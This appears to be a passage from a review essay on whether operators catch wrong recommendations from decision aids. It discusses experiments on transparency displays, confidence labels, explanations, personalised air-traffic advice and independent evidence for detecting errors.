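Participants in the study by Mercado and colleagues may have rejected more bad advice because they had more reason to be suspicious. Their aid was right in only 63 percent of missions, compared with 75 percent or more in most of the Australian experiments. One Australian result supports this explanation. Among people with the fuller display, those using the more reliable of two aids rejected a smaller share of its wrong recommendations. If this holds outside the laboratory, making an aid more reliable will also make its remaining errors harder to catch. But Mercado's team also told participants what the aid was unsure about, which could explain the difference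 instead, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

Stating the aid's overall confidence is not an adequate substitute. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant 90 and 60 percent. They rejected 74 percent of the wrong recommendations that came with lower confidence, but 64 percent of those that came with higher confidence. The label made them more or less willing to agree with the aid, but did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

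In a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence displays made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. However, few manufacturers would sell an aid like the one in this study. When its confidence was low, it was right only 25 percent of the time, so doing the opposite of what it advised was a good strategy.

### Leaving people to choose when to check

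In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, being able to switch on the fuller display did not make people more accurate. The first experiment had 73 students and the second had 88. The aid was wrong on a fifth of missions.

Participants chose to open the extra information on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though doing so carried no penalty. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it. In the first, participants opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people more vulnerable to an aid's mistakes on cases that look easy.

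The researchers also raised the stakes on some missions in the first experiment by cutting people's bonus more for errors. People opened the fuller display on 40 percent of these high-risk missions and 37 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. An earlier experiment, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used the same kind of incentive but also gave participants a calculator for checking the advice. In that experiment, higher stakes led people to check more and reject more of the bad advice. Higher stakes may help mainly when people have a separate way to check the advice, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

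### Information with and without a recommendation

Woods and Miller worried that a recommendation discourages people from examining the evidence behind it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by varying the recommendation and the extra information independently. They divided 142 students into three groups. One saw no extra information, one saw the aid's calculated scores, and one saw the scores and how the aid had worked them out. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The aid recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5 percent of missions.

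People chose the right vehicle on 89 percent of missions with recommendations and 85 percent without. The aid alone was right on 82.5 percent, so people with its advice did better than either alone, as Woods said a joint system should. Among people who had extra information, the figures were 91 percent with recommendations and 86 percent without.

This gives some idea of how many errors they caught. If they had accepted every good recommendation, they would still have needed to reject almost half of the bad ones to reach 91 percent:

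(0.91 − 0.825) / 0.175 = 0.49

Since they presumably rejected some good advice too, the true share was probably higher.

After each choice, these participants judged whether the extra information was accurate. They were right 93 percent of the time with a recommendation and 94 percent without one. The difference supports the worry that recommendations reduce scrutiny, but it amounts to less than one mission in a block of 60.

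The 93 percent is impressive because roughly a third of the displays contained an error, including some too small to change the recommendation. Even if every wrong judgement was a missed error, participants caught at least 78 percent of the errors. It may have helped that they knew they would have to judge the information and had 60 seconds per mission, compared with 25 in the experiment where people rejected 73 percent of bad advice. Asking operators to confirm an aid's inputs before they accept its advice might be worth testing, though they could start confirming the inputs without checking them.

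For an aid of this quality, the study is evidence against withholding the recommendation. It gives weaker support to Gegoff and colleagues' further conclusion that extra information helps only alongside a recommendation. They found that extra information had a significant benefit with recommendations and no significant benefit without them, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.28).

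### Explanations that persuade

Earlier work on machine learning found that explanations can increase people's agreement with a program without improving their judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a program that was about as accurate as they were. People and program did better together than separately. Explaining the advice helped no more than showing the program's confidence, and it made people more likely to accept the program's answer whether it was right or wrong.

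A display can also make errors harder to notice without persuading anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's whole formula and others saw only its predictions. Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's output when the formula was short, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded these participants.

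That finding complicates the view that a machine's reasoning should be readable. The formula was simple and the display showed it accurately, yet people who could follow the calculation were less likely to notice that its result made no sense. Someone studying how much each bathroom adds to the price may never ask whether a small apartment with three bathrooms is unusual. Meeting Michie's requirement that people can follow a program therefore does not ensure that they can refute it.

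*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment with unmanned vehicles, by Bhaskara and colleagues, that had a similar result. Greater transparency led people to reject bad advice less often and made them worse overall at telling it from good advice. Most of the vehicle studies, however, found that transparency either had no effect on how often people rejected bad advice or increased it on average.

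Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they learned the tasks in an hour or less. The Australian students should also have found it easier to stay alert than a plant operator would. They found out after every mission whether the aid had been right, whereas an operator may wait hours to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. They also saw dozens of wrong recommendations in one session, and an operator with a good aid might see one in a year.

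Expertise does not fully protect operators from accepting wrong advice. The airline pilots who accepted Hanover in the simulator knew that traffic matters, but nothing on the screen prompted them to look for it.

### Advice in the operator's own style

A designer could try to improve acceptance of an aid's advice by making the aid solve problems as its operator would. The European MAHALO project examined this in air traffic control by developing a machine-learning aid that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. In simulations with controllers, the project varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own style and how much the display explained the advice.

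MAHALO built on the 2014 experiment that replayed controllers' own solutions. When several solutions are safe, one controller may prefer to turn the faster aircraft, while another turns whichever will pass behind. An aid that matches the controller's preference can prevent disagreement over two equally safe turns.

Advice can match a controller's style and still be wrong. A trial that varies style and explanation can show what makes controllers accept advice, but it can test whether they catch errors only if some of the advice is wrong. A higher acceptance rate would be an improvement only if controllers still rejected unsafe proposals.

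Imitation also makes agreement between the operator and the aid weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller misjudges one conflict in ten and so does the aid. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one conflict in a hundred. If the aid has learned the controller's habits, including the same mistakes, both will be wrong about ten in a hundred, and each time the advice will confirm the controller's error. Personalising the choice between safe solutions avoids most of this danger, as long as a separate calculation first establishes which are safe.

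### What makes an error detectable

An operator needs evidence that would look different if the recommendation were right in order to catch a wrong one. As with the leak warning, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times more likely it is when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose an aid is wrong in one case out of ten. If its explanations are equally convincing whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, they don't help the operator decide whether to believe the diagnosis. Now suppose a separate instrument contradicts the aid in 80 percent of its wrong diagnoses and 5 percent of its right ones. A contradiction is then 16 times as likely when the aid is wrong, and it raises the chance that the aid is wrong from 10 to 64 percent. The instrument can therefore be much more useful than the explanation, even if it gives much less detail, provided it doesn't fail in the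 same cases as the aid.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested the value of evidence about the situation itself. Ninety people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Only some saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. All ninety saw charts of the proposed landing and made an initial decision, which they could change after learning what the aid recommended.

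Before the aid's answer appeared, people who had not seen the conditions agreed with it on 60 to 85 percent of missions. For people who had seen them, the figure was mostly between 80 and 95 percent. After the answer appeared, agreement averaged about 90 percent in every group, because people who had not seen the conditions switched to the aid's answer more often.

Srivastava and colleagues describe this switching as over-reliance, but the aid in their experiment was always right, so everyone who switched to its answer was right to switch. People still overruled it about one time in ten. The experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a wrong answer. It does show that information about the process helped people reach the right answer themselves, without an explanation of how the aid worked. Someone who has worked out the right answer has a reason to object when the aid is wrong.

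Evidence helps operators little if they don't have time to examine it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes earlier experiments in which time pressure or a second task made people use the aid less well, and fuller displays did not offset this effect.

Operators also need enough skill to interpret the evidence. In the second of the two experiments on switchable displays, the fuller display made no significant difference to how well people told good advice from bad in the first block of 50 missions, but by the last block, people with the fuller display did better than those with the sparser one. The same researchers report unpublished data in which people who were better at controlling their attention gained more from fuller displays. Training on the plant alone may therefore not be enough, and operators probably need practice at finding errors with the display they will use.

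To catch a wrong recommendation, an operator needs to have contrary evidence on the screen, time to examine it, and the ability to understand it. Suppose the screen shows contrary evidence for 90 percent of wrong recommendations. If the operator has time to examine it in 70 percent of those cases, and understands it in 80 percent of the cases examined, the operator catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half of the errors. Showing contrary evidence for every wrong recommendation would raise this only to 56 percent. An owner who already has a good display would gain more by giving the operator more time or training.

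### Which displays supply independent evidence

Displays of the controlled process are operators' most direct source of independent evidence about whether advice is right. Like the diagram of blocked headings, they can show operators that a program has chosen badly from good data. They can't reveal an error caused by bad data if the display uses the same data as the program.

Displaying the machine's reasons can help when they include facts that the operator can check elsewhere. In the Australian experiments, operators could find an error by comparing the bars with the map, which showed traffic that the aid had left out. Without the map, the same bars would have seemed to justify the wrong vehicle. Likewise, operators can find a bad rule when the rules use human concepts, but they need another reading for comparison to find a false one.

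If an aid hides its computation, the operator has only the recommendation to judge, unless other instruments show the process. An aid that gives information without recommending an action lets operators form their own view, but that information may come from the same faulty source that would have led to a bad recommendation.

In the nuclear control room, if the pressuriser's only level gauge drifted downwards when there was no leak, the diagnosis, the stated reasons, the water balance and the forecast would all indicate a leak, because they all use that gauge. A flow meter showing no flow in the sampling line would contradict them, but the operator would need time to look at it and would have to know what it meant.
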